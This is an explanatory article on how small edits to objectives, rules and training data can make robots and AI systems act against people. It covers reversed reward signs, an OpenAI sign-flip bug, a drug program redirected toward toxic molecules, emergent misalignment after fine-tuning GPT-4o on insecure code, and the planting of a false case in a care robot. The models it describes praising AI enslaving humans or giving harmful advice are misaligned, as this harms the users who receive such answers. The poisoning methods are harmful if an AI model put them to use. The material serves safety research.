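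Small losses can add up when a robot makes many decisions. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is below 1. If an edit changes the reward at each step by at most ε, the total loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is 200ε, so an edit that looks negligible in one decision may matter over a long task.

### The distance between two objectives

A weakness of ε is that it depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the scores a great deal, but a robot that takes the highest-scoring action will behave as before.

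*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure called EPIC that avoids this problem. It was designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so the reward function is its objective. EPIC compares two reward functions without training a program on either.

EPIC works in two stages. It first removes "shaping", which means bonuses that cancel out over time, such as a reward for entering a room with an equal charge for leaving it. Shaping can make two reward functions look different even though the same behaviour is best under both. EPIC then takes a broad sample of possible moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the rewards that the two functions give them. The distance is:

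D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when the functions differ only in scale and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated. Reversing the sign of a reward function also reverses the sign of the version without shaping, so the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the largest possible value.

The warehouse robot makes a single decision, so there is no shaping to remove, and we can calculate the distance from the five scores, counting each action equally.

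| Edit | Largest change in a score (ε) | Loss by the original objective | Distance | Person's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w from 1.1 to 0.3 | 8 | 0 | 0.29 | 5, then 5 |
| w from 0.23 to 0.21 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 5, then −4 |
| w from 1 to −1 | 20 | 7 | 0.88 | 5, then −4 |
| Whole objective reversed at w = 1 | 22 | 22 | 1 | 5, then −10 |

The edit in the first row has no effect on behaviour, yet its distance is much greater than that of the edit in the second row. The larger distance is a useful warning because the first edit can change behaviour when the robot can no longer share. If the aisle is too narrow for two, for example, the robot with a weight of 1.1 helps the person, giving her an outcome of +10, while the robot with a weight of 0.3 takes her parts, giving her −4. Gleave and colleagues make the same point about testing in general. A program that has learned to rank the second-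 and third-best options the wrong way round will behave perfectly until the best option is unavailable.

They also prove that a small distance between two reward functions limits how far the best behaviour under one can fall below the best possible score under the other. A large distance may cause no loss, though. For example, all behaviour is equally good in a world where the next state is random whatever the program does.

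The guarantee also depends on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function for a maze, called Mirage, that matched the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. When the sample came from random wandering, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, and when it came from an expert heading straight for the goal, the distance was practically 0. But programs trained on Mirage averaged −30.4 on the true reward, compared with −5.2 for programs trained on the true reward. A sample that mixed random and expert moves gave a distance of 0.397, which revealed the problem. Someone could hide a harmful edit to a robot's objective in the same way, by changing the score only in situations that testers are unlikely to try.

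Later papers address other weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike those they were trained on, where the rewards may be inaccurate. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses cases where few of the possible moves are available for comparison. The first problem matters less for a hand-written objective like the warehouse robot's, because its formula gives a definite score to any outcome.

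### Leaving out one value

So far h has stood for everything that matters to the person. But she cares about many things, and an objective might include most of them and leave one out. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) argued that a single omission could be disastrous.

Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether either really happened, and so produce only the feeling. He claims that more than one such omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would be.

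The argument assumes that the AI is powerful enough to shape the whole future and that nobody corrects it along the way. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) includes the first assumption when it defines value fragility as the tendency of slightly different values to lead in importantly different directions under *extreme* optimisation. *Complexity of value* (Yudkowsky, 2016) makes the second explicit by considering an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans".

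*On the fragility of values* objects that values are fairly robust once someone has specified them fully. Adding a little of some other goal to a complete description of human values would still produce a good world, so the fragile part is getting the description right. The 2ε bound supports this, because if the extra goal never changes a score by more than ε, the result is at most 2ε worse. But leaving out a value isn't a small change in this sense, even if it takes only one line, because the missing term might have changed some scores enormously.

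In a reply to the same post, a reader objects that people often get things that nobody is trying to maximise. For example, the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide, though nobody aims to. The warehouse robot that ignores the person but shares because it has nothing to take is a similar case. The objection seems right for many everyday situations, but it doesn't settle whether such lucky by-products would persist as the optimiser became more powerful.

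In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. She gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, every such objective eventually reduces her well-being below any given level.

Their own example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100.

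Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 16. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. As the system improves these two, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. A sensible designer would stop there, but the system can still raise revenue and engagement by lowering diversity and well-being further. It continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are at 0. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

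In this example the damage stops when diversity reaches 0, because pushing it lower would use up space instead of freeing it. The theorem requires an omitted attribute that can fall much further. It also requires that resources be scarce, so that raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another, and that these trades eventually leave the person worse off. The robot must also pursue its objective to the limit, without the objective changing along the way.

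The theorem therefore gives conditions under which interests that don't clash at first must eventually clash. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid this. If the robot can keep all the omitted attributes exactly as they were, any gain measured by its objective can be a real gain for the person. But they admit this is hard when nobody has a list of the omitted attributes.

The other way to avoid this problem is for the person to update the objective regularly, so that it always covers what she cares about most at that moment. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often she updates the objective, doesn't waste resources, and doesn't interfere with her ability to make those updates. If it might waste resources, the only safe policy in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

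The Bristol robots are far from meeting these conditions. The shell-game assistant has only five actions, which limits the harm it can do, and competition for a single reward is enough to explain the harm in the experiment, without runaway optimisation. The experiment is therefore little evidence for Yudkowsky's argument or for the theorem.

### Reversed rewards among learning agents

Both the theorem and the warehouse example involve one robot and one person. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, simulated groups of 16 programs that learned from experience. In each of 30,000 episodes, every program used only the others' most recent moves to pick a partner, then played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Each program received a reward of 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected,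 it received 4 and its partner received 0.

One type of program was selfish and learned from its own payoff. Four had prosocial rewards, and four had antisocial ones that were their opposites:

| Prosocial reward | Antisocial counterpart |
|---|---|
| The two players' total payoff | Minus the total payoff |
| A penalty for defecting against a partner who last cooperated | A reward for the same act |
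| Equality between the two payoffs | Inequality between them |
| A reward for cooperating | A reward for defecting |

Each antisocial reward is the one beside it with the sign reversed. Those in the last two rows also have a constant added, which doesn't affect which action is best. But the payoffs imply that the reversed programs should behave quite differently from one another.

A program that minimises the total payoff should always defect, since each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total. A selfish program should also defect in a single round, so an observer of that round couldn't tell them apart. Their choice of partners might distinguish them, because the selfish program does best against a cooperator and the minimising program does best against another defector.

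The program that seeks inequality should exploit cooperators, taking 4 and leaving them 0. But against a defector, it creates the most inequality by cooperating, which gives the defector 4 and itself 0. Reversing a prosocial objective can thus benefit the least cooperative partners.

The size of the rewards for particular acts mattered much less than their sign. Tennant and colleagues set the size to 5, close to the highest payoff in the game, and found that smaller values didn't change the overall results. Their programs learned only from the moral reward, so it didn't have to outweigh self-interest. The warehouse robot's objective includes both, so the size of w matters as well.

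The researchers ran nine populations, each with eight programs of one type and one of every other type. They found that certain moral types could steer selfish ones towards more cooperation. Partner choice probably helped, since cooperating could get a selfish program picked more often. Earlier work they cite found that partner selection could produce cooperation even in an entirely selfish population. The player in the shell game had no such influence over the competitive robot, because the player couldn't choose another assistant.

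## Edits to rules, priorities, thresholds and user settings

Designers can also write ethics as ranked rules. Under the First Law in Isaac Asimov's fiction, a robot may not injure a person or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Under the Second, it must obey people's orders unless this breaks the First, and under the Third, it must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. A strict ranking still has to be somewhere in the code, where it can be edited, though it looks harder to corrupt than a weight because no amount of obedience can make up for harm to a person.

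### A formula for Asimov's laws

In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield built a robot to follow these laws, using the same arena and the same kind of Nao robots as in the later shell game. The arena had two small tables, A and B, instead of buttons, and the experimenters declared one of them dangerous. The proxy human either stood still or walked towards a table at up to 3 cm per second. It could also give the ethical robot a spoken order to go to A or B. The ethical robot could walk at up to 8 cm per second, fast enough to cut in front of the proxy human.

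The Ethical Layer considered walking to either table or to one of three points on the proxy human's path, and it calculated three values for each action:

- H is the person's safety. It follows the same curve as q in the shell game, so it is 0.08 at the dangerous table and 0.92 half a metre away.
- R is the robot's own safety, on the same curve.
- O is obedience. It is 1 if the robot follows an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if nobody has given one.

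It then combined them into a score, D:

D = R + 0.75 × O, if H is above 0.75

D = H, if H is 0.75 or less

H passes 0.75 when the person is about 36 cm from the danger. If an action leaves the person further away than that, the robot scores it by obedience and its own safety; otherwise, it scores the action only by the person's safety.

The table applies the formula to the four experiments. It assumes that the tables in the experiments are far apart and that the robot makes its rescues half a metre from the danger.

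| Experiment | What the robot did | Score | Main alternative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot starts towards the dangerous table, no order | Went to the safe table | 1.00 | Carry on | 0.08 |
| 2. Proxy human orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed | 0.83 | Go to the safe table | 0.25 |
| 3. Proxy human walks towards danger, no order | Blocked its path | 0.92 | Go to the safe table | 0.08 |
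| 4. As in 3, but with an order to go to the safe table | Blocked its path, then obeyed | 0.17 | Obey at once | 0.08 |

(We read the sign before O as multiplication by 0.75. If the formula subtracted 0.75 instead, a rescue that broke an order could score at most 1 − 1 − 0.75 = −0.75, and the robot would have failed the fourth experiment.)

In that experiment, the rescue scores only about 0.1 higher than the next best action. According to the paper, the layer steps in only if this difference is at least 0.2, which would have prevented the rescue. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint about the same robot, instead compares the best action with the worst. That rule permits the rescue, and the robot probably used it, since the shell-game robot did too.

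The formula also doesn't fully preserve the ranking. A rescue that requires breaking an order scores R − 0.75, which exceeds 0.08 only if the robot can stop at least 41 cm from the danger. If it had to stop 30 cm away, the rescue would score −0.13. The robot would then follow its order and let the person walk into danger, breaking the First Law even without any edits.

The preprint's scoring rule avoids this by counting only the person's safety, not the robot's, whenever there is an order or the person is in danger. If the robot is ordered into a dangerous place, all its options score equally, so the layer doesn't interfere and the robot obeys.

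In that version, when two proxy humans walked towards two dangerous places, the robot went to save the slower one, although the faster one was in more urgent danger. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this.

### Three edits

The first edit sets the safety threshold to 0. H is never as low as 0, so the robot now scores every action by obedience and its own safety. The second reverses the obedience term, so that the robot gains 0.75 by disobeying an order and loses 0.75 by following one. The third swaps H and R throughout the formula, which is meant to put self-preservation above human safety.

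| Version | Experiment 3: rescue / leave | Experiment 4: rescue / leave | Result for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.08 | Safe in both |
| Threshold set to 0 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.75 | Harmed in both |
| Obedience reversed | 0.92 / 0.08 | 1.67 / 0.08 | Safe in both |
| H and R exchanged | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.83 | Safe in 3, harmed in 4 |

Setting the threshold to 0 produces an indifferent robot. It gains nothing when the person is hurt, but it won't give up any of its own safety to prevent the injury. It still obeys orders, including orders that would put someone else in danger.

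Any threshold between about 0.08 and 0.92 would give the same results in all four experiments, because the proxy human always ended up either at the dangerous table or at least half a metre from it. If the threshold were lowered from 0.75 to 0.08, the robot would therefore still pass every test, but it would treat a person one centimetre from the danger as safe. Lowering it further to 0.07 would make the robot abandon the person altogether.

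Of these edits, reversing obedience comes closest to making the robot hostile. The robot's model of the person includes a preference for having her orders followed, and the edited robot scores actions higher when they frustrate that preference. If she orders it to the safe table, it walks to the dangerous one, which scores 0.83 while the safe one scores 0.25. But it still protects her, and in the fourth experiment its preference for rescuing her is even stronger because the rescue breaks an order. She could also regain control by asking for the opposite of what she wants, at least while there are only two places to go.

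Exchanging H and R was meant to put the Third Law above the First. The robot counts itself as safe enough once it is 36 cm from the danger, so in the third experiment it still rescues the person. In the fourth, it leaves her to be hurt because it is following an order under the Second Law, rather than to protect itself. Her safety used to decide the score whenever she was in danger, but now it is one term in a sum where an order counts for more.

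### Rules without a combined score

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, replaces the formula with if-then-else statements that compare two actions at a time, in the order of Asimov's laws. It also adds two lower-priority rules. If the person is far from danger, the robot prefers to arrive early at the point where it will block her path, in case its prediction is wrong. If she is close, the robot prefers a shorter walk, because it could fall over while walking.

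The designers wanted a decision process that people could read and software could formally verify. A strict ranking also closes the gap in the formula, because the robot never weighs a person's safety against the combined total of a broken order and a risk to itself.

However, it doesn't make a harmful edit harder. Suppose the robot first compared actions by how far they keep it from danger, and considered the person's safety second. It would abandon her even in the third experiment, because the far table is always a little safer for it than the place where it could block her. Under the formula, the robot still rescued her in that experiment when H and R were exchanged.

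Reversing the top rule in a strict ranking is even worse. Self-interest sometimes held back the warehouse robot with a negative weight, but a ranked robot that preferred the action leaving the person *nearest* to danger would use its other rules only to break ties. Those rules could not override the reversed one, because of the same strict priority that protects the person when the top rule is correct.

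*Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a 2020 survey, describes a third way to encode Asimov's laws. The system gives each action a utility for each law and picks the action with the highest total. It can obey a request, disobey it, or suggest an alternative. In such a system, the ranking of the laws depends on the sizes of the utilities, so changing one of them can reorder the laws without rearranging any code.

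### Losing the duty to act

Asimov considered what would happen if someone shortened the First Law. In his story "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research station work near radiation that is harmless to them for short periods but destroys robots' brains. Ordinary robots keep rushing in to pull them out, so the station obtains some robots that may not injure people but have no duty to prevent harm. When someone angrily tells one of these robots to get lost, it hides among 62 ordinary robots that look the same.

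Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist sent to find it, explains the danger. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing that it was quick enough to catch it, so letting go would not count as injuring him. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, because nothing in its laws would require it to act. The robot could therefore kill the man in two steps, both permitted by the shortened law.

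Winfield (2025) stresses the same clause because it lets a robot be "morally proactive". Bremner and colleagues agree that a ban on harming people isn't enough, and gave their robot a planner that proposes rescues when every ordinary action would leave someone in danger.

The duty to act is harder to remove from the 2017 formula than from Asimov's First Law, because the formula has no separate inaction clause to delete. H measures where the person ends up, regardless of whether the robot put her there or failed to stop her. To remove the duty, a programmer would have to add code that compares each action with doing nothing and counts only the harm the robot adds.

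That longer edit would reproduce Calvin's loophole. When the robot considered dropping the weight, it would predict catching it and find no harm. When it recalculated a second later, doing nothing would mean that the weight hit the man, so letting it fall would add no harm. The original robot doesn't compare its actions with doing nothing, so it would see that the man was about to be hit and catch the weight.

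### Deleting a rule and reversing it

These cases suggest that deleting a constraint leaves the robot to act on its other goals, while reversing a duty gives it a harmful goal. They support the first part of this claim well. With the threshold at 0, self-preservation and obedience determined what the robot did. In Asimov's story, the shortened law does not make the robot want to kill anyone, and a motive for using the loophole would have to come from elsewhere, such as its order to stay lost.

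But a deletion isn't necessarily milder than a reversal. The competitive shell-game robot simply ignored the player's outcome, and the player still never won.

Reversing obedience created a new goal, but the person came to no harm in the experiments because a higher-priority rule still protected her. Reversing a duty is most dangerous when that duty was the one keeping the person safe and no other rule ranks above it.

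Sometimes an unedited rule also does harm, and deleting it would help. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that had to get people out during a fire at night, when they needed light to find their way. The designers had given "people are safe" a value of 10 and "lights on" a value of −1, because lights use electricity.

The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. One of its conditions is that the bad result must not be the means to the good one. Switching on the lights had a negative value and was the means of helping people escape, so the system ruled out the evacuation.

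A system that added the values would have got 9 and evacuated. Under the rule, any negative value for the lights blocks the escape, so −0.001 has the same effect as −1. Changing −0.001 to 0 would remove this objection and could reverse the decision. The limit on losses from small changes in an objective doesn't apply here because it depends on the robot taking the action with the highest score.

Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that approval by the people affected isn't enough to show that a system is correct. Each value looked reasonable, and many people would have missed how the values interacted with the rule. Even the system's designers couldn't agree on a fix, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the escape.

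### Settings that people are meant to change

Some designers want a robot's ethics to be easy to edit. Vanderelst and Winfield list adaptability as an advantage of a separate Ethical Layer, because different users might need or prefer different settings.

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting passengers of self-driving cars choose in advance how the car should act in an accident where some loss is unavoidable. The settings would correspond to different moral approaches. The manufacturer would have to provide them and make sure that the car carried out the passengers' choice.

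Suppose such a knob sets a number k between 0 and 1, and the car minimises k times the risk to its passengers plus (1 − k) times the risk to people outside. Swerving has a 10% risk of killing its passenger and no risk for a pedestrian. Braking in a straight line has a 1% risk of killing the passenger and a 40% risk of killing the pedestrian. The car swerves if k is below about 0.82, but above that it brakes and puts the pedestrian in danger.

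At k = 1 the car ignores the risk to the pedestrian, but no value in the allowed range makes it prefer to hit her. If a software fault let k reach 1.2, that risk would have a weight of −0.2. Between two actions equally safe for the passenger, the car would choose the one more likely to kill the pedestrian. The check that rejects out-of-range values may therefore be the most important part of an adjustable setting.

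*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) limits the effect of the settings in another way. A simulated care robot reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident keeps acknowledging the reminders without taking the medicine, and the robot has to decide whether to remind them again, record the missed dose, or alert a care worker. Three settings define the robot's "character": how much it values the resident's autonomy, how much it values their wellbeing, and how much risk it accepts.

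The robot also has programmed rules and a collection of cases judged by a care practitioner with more than ten years of experience. The settings have an effect only when the rules and the most similar cases disagree about an action, in which case they help decide which prevails. Even an absurd setting therefore can't make the robot accept an action that both reject.

The researchers tested robots with four different characters in six situations, varying the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. In three of the situations, including both in which missing the medicine could be fatal, all four robots alerted the care worker. The robots differed when less was at stake. With a painkiller and no earlier missed doses, the robot that strongly favoured autonomy and accepted risk eventually just recorded the missed dose. A more cautious robot with the same respect for autonomy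 kept reminding the resident, and the one that favoured wellbeing alerted the care worker.

Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour in each situation from 1 to 5. Only one of the 48 ratings was below 3, and it was for a robot that kept asking the resident to take a minor medicine. One ethicist thought the robots tuned for autonomy should have respected the resident's autonomy more, even against the expert's opinion. That would make the settings more meaningful but remove the limit that keeps them safe.

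The collection of cases is a better target for someone who wants to do harm. The robot consults the three most similar cases and gives closer ones more weight. A case at a distance of 0.1 or less gets a weight of 10, while one at 0.3 gets about 3.3. One false case planted within 0.1 of a particular situation could therefore outweigh two genuine ones at 0.3. Ramanayake and Nallur recommend editing the cases when the settings can't produce the behaviour a care home wants, and they note that the robot records which cases influenced each decision. That record would also help someone trace a false case.

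### Could a typo reverse the robot's priorities?

Before working on the care robot, Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, called the Asimov robot's ethics "extremely fragile". He warned that a typo that left the code valid could completely reverse the robot's priorities.

We can test the warning by changing one character of the formula at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
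| Safety threshold from 0.75 to 0.65 | None in the four experiments |
| Safety threshold from 0.75 to 1.75 | Robot always puts the person's safety first but stops protecting itself |
| Safety threshold from 0.75 to 0.05 | Robot ignores the person's safety |
| Weight on obedience from 0.75 to 0.15 | Robot refuses an order to enter danger |
| Weight on obedience from 0.75 to 0.95 | Robot leaves the person in danger rather than break an order |
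| "Above 0.75" becomes "below 0.75" | Robot can score more when the person is harmed than when she is safe |

Nallur is right that a typo could do this. Setting the obedience weight to 0.15 puts the Third Law above the Second, and setting it to 0.95 puts the Second above the First. The change to 0.95 is the worst because, with an order to follow, the robot can score 1.75 if the person comes to harm and at most 1 if she doesn't, so it would prefer her to be harmed. This robot can do little to act on that preference except stand aside, but one that could point or speak might lead her into danger.

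"Completely" overstates the effect of most of these typos. One has no effect that the experiments would reveal, another makes the person safer, and the obedience weight can be anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.84 without changing any result in the table of experiments. The most harmful typo is easy to catch, because it would make the robot fail three of the four experiments.

Robots that use ranked rules rather than utilities have the same problem. A programmer could reverse the First Law just as quickly by typing the wrong comparison sign, because in both designs a few characters of code determine whose interests come first.

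Nallur also says that the only way to validate a robot's ethics is through expensive and careful experiments. A much cheaper first step can catch typos in a formula like this one, such as a reversed sign. A developer can put the predicted outcomes of the four experiments into the code and check which action it selects. Researchers have gone further and formally proved properties of rule-based versions. Experiments with real robots are still necessary to find out whether the predictions are right.

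## Reversed and narrowly retrained objectives in learned systems

For nearly every robot discussed so far, a programmer wrote down the ethics explicitly, so an engineer can find the line that states them. Many AI systems have no such line because their developers train them on examples or rewards. Any resulting values are stored somewhere in millions or billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A small edit can still turn such a system against people, but it is usually an edit to the rewards or examples used in training.

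### A language model trained with the wrong sign

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally made roughly the same change to a language model that Vanderelst and Winfield had made on purpose to the shell-game assistant. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes their attempt to train a model to continue book excerpts in a cheerful style. People picked the best of four possible continuations at a time, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce text that the second model scored highly. When the code worked, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time.

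The objective had two terms:

R = r − β·k

Here r is the predicted rating, and k measures how far the text has drifted from what the original model would have written. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of producing the text and the original model's. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, the model produces meaningless strings that score well. In one run without it, the model repeated words, as in "easily easily easily".

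Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. They don't give the algebra, but presumably one minus sign applied to the whole objective and another to the penalty inside it, so the penalty still worked normally. The table shows the difference with invented values and a β of 0.1.

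| Continuation | r | k | Correct: r − βk | Whole objective reversed: −r + βk | Penalty flipped as well: −r − βk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Offensive and fluent | −3 | 5 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 200 | −21 | 21 | −19 |

When the whole objective is reversed and nothing else changes, gibberish easily scores highest, because every departure from ordinary language raises the score. The second flip penalizes those departures again, so the offensive text scores highest.

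Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the ideal result of this training, in which the model writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ·e^(r/β), where ρ is the original model's probability for that text and r is the text's rating. Reversing the sign of r changes this to ρ·e^(−r/β). Gibberish remains rare because its ρ is close to zero, but among fluent texts the worst-rated ones become the most likely. With β at 0.1, lowering a text's rating by one point makes it about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others.

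The raters were told to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. Because the objective was reversed, the model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a faulty training run, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

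The reversed model did so much damage because the rating model had learned well what people object to. What it had learned was just as useful for the reversed objective, as Walter's model of the shell-game player would be. The shell-game assistant uses its objective about once a second, so correcting the line of code fixes its behavior. But correcting the sign in the training code does not change a model that has already learned from the wrong one, so the developers have to train it again.

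### A drug-design program that rewarded toxicity

In the second case, a company reversed an objective on purpose. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how the organisers of an arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug developer, to talk about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. To prepare, the company took a program that penalised toxicity in the molecules it proposed and made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours, the program generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, though nobody made any of them.

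*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer methods for designing cancer drugs, describes the edit as little more than a change of sign. According to the review, the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such a program and how much it would then produce, but no one tested whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted.

A designer probably cannot remove this risk while keeping the program useful. The program must predict toxicity to avoid toxic molecules, and anyone who can edit the score can use the same prediction to search for them.

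In both cases, training or scoring still depended on an explicit formula, so the shell-game result applies with little change. Parts of the formula were learned, but its sign was in code that people could read. In 2025, researchers found a less expected kind of failure without changing any sign.

### Training on bad code

Developers often adapt a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer was code with an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

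The fine-tuned model also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They had another model score each answer for harm from 0 to 100 and dropped incoherent answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure rose to about 50%.

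Three comparison groups help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code didn't become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Models that had learned to comply with harmful requests didn't either, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the two problems are different. The third group was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with examples in which the user had asked for it, such as for teaching, and these models also stayed largely normal.

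That last comparison is the most informative because the answers were identical and only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the content of an answer matters less than the intention behind it, as the model represents it. Giving code with a hidden flaw deceives a user who wanted working software, but it is a reasonable response to a user who wanted an example of a flaw.

Fine-tuning on data other than code can also produce misalignment. The same group instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instructions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave some misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

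Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In one version of their experiment, which closely resembles the 2019 bug, they used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in one subject, and the model's behaviour became worse across unrelated questions. So reversing an objective in one narrow area can affect behaviour outside it. Reversing the warehouse robot's formula could not do this, because the formula covered only the warehouse.

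### How little training is enough

Fine-tuning can be small in several ways, including the number of parameters it adjusts. Wang and colleagues summarise work by Turner and others, who reduced that number until they were training only a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. A matrix is one of the large tables of numbers that make up a model, and a rank-1 adapter changes it using one new number for each row and one for each column. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 10,000 columns, that means 15,000 trainable numbers for 50 million entries. In a model with 14 billion parameters, this would be about one trainable number per million parameters. Turner's group also found that models of this size could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent.

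This is a small edit in one sense only, since 15,000 numbers can alter every entry of the matrix and, through it, every answer.

Harmful examples can also cause misalignment when they are a minority of the training data. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, though with code the threshold was 75%.

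Training examples that look harmless can also make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated number sequences and the researchers removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Nobody could spot this change by reading the training data, whereas a reviewer of the shell-game code could have seen the minus sign.

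### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The leading explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of writers and speakers in its original training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens whatever makes such code more likely, which can include the model's tendency to imitate a malicious character. Such a character also lies and gives dangerous advice, so the model becomes more likely to do those things too.

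To look for a misaligned character inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They chose 1,000 features whose activity had risen after harmful fine-tuning, then strengthened or weakened each one. The one they call the "toxic persona" had the clearest effect. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

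This feature is the nearest thing in a language model to the weight w in the warehouse robot's objective. The researchers adjust it by multiplying a fixed list of numbers by a positive or negative strength and adding the result to the model's internal activity. The sign of the strength determines which way the behaviour shifts. Nobody wrote the feature, though, and finding it took a large search.

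Later work with openly available models supports this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four of them. Steering a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in normal models and brought misaligned ones back close to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant part of the model's activity before any harmful fine-tuning. This is better evidence that the activity helps cause misalignment, since a feature found only afterwards might be another effect of the fine-tuning.

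This feature probably does not control misalignment in every model. Earlier research reported that models trained on different harmful datasets changed internally in almost the same direction, with similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical). *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) confirms this for datasets of advice or general chat, but finds low or even negative similarity between their directions and those from code datasets. Removing the direction found in an insecure-code model from a model trained on bad medical advice made the second model more misaligned, so a repair based on one kind of harmful training could worsen the misalignment caused by another.

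*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different mechanism, in which harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep the characters it plays distinct. It proposes a test that could separate the two explanations by training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to answer questionnaires in various characters the same way it did before the training. If the assistant still turned harmful, the collapse of the characters couldn't fully explain the change.

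### Can more training repair it?

At first, misalignment looked easy to repair. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, left 0.5% misaligned. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) likewise reports that further training mostly brought misalignment close to zero, whatever task had caused it.

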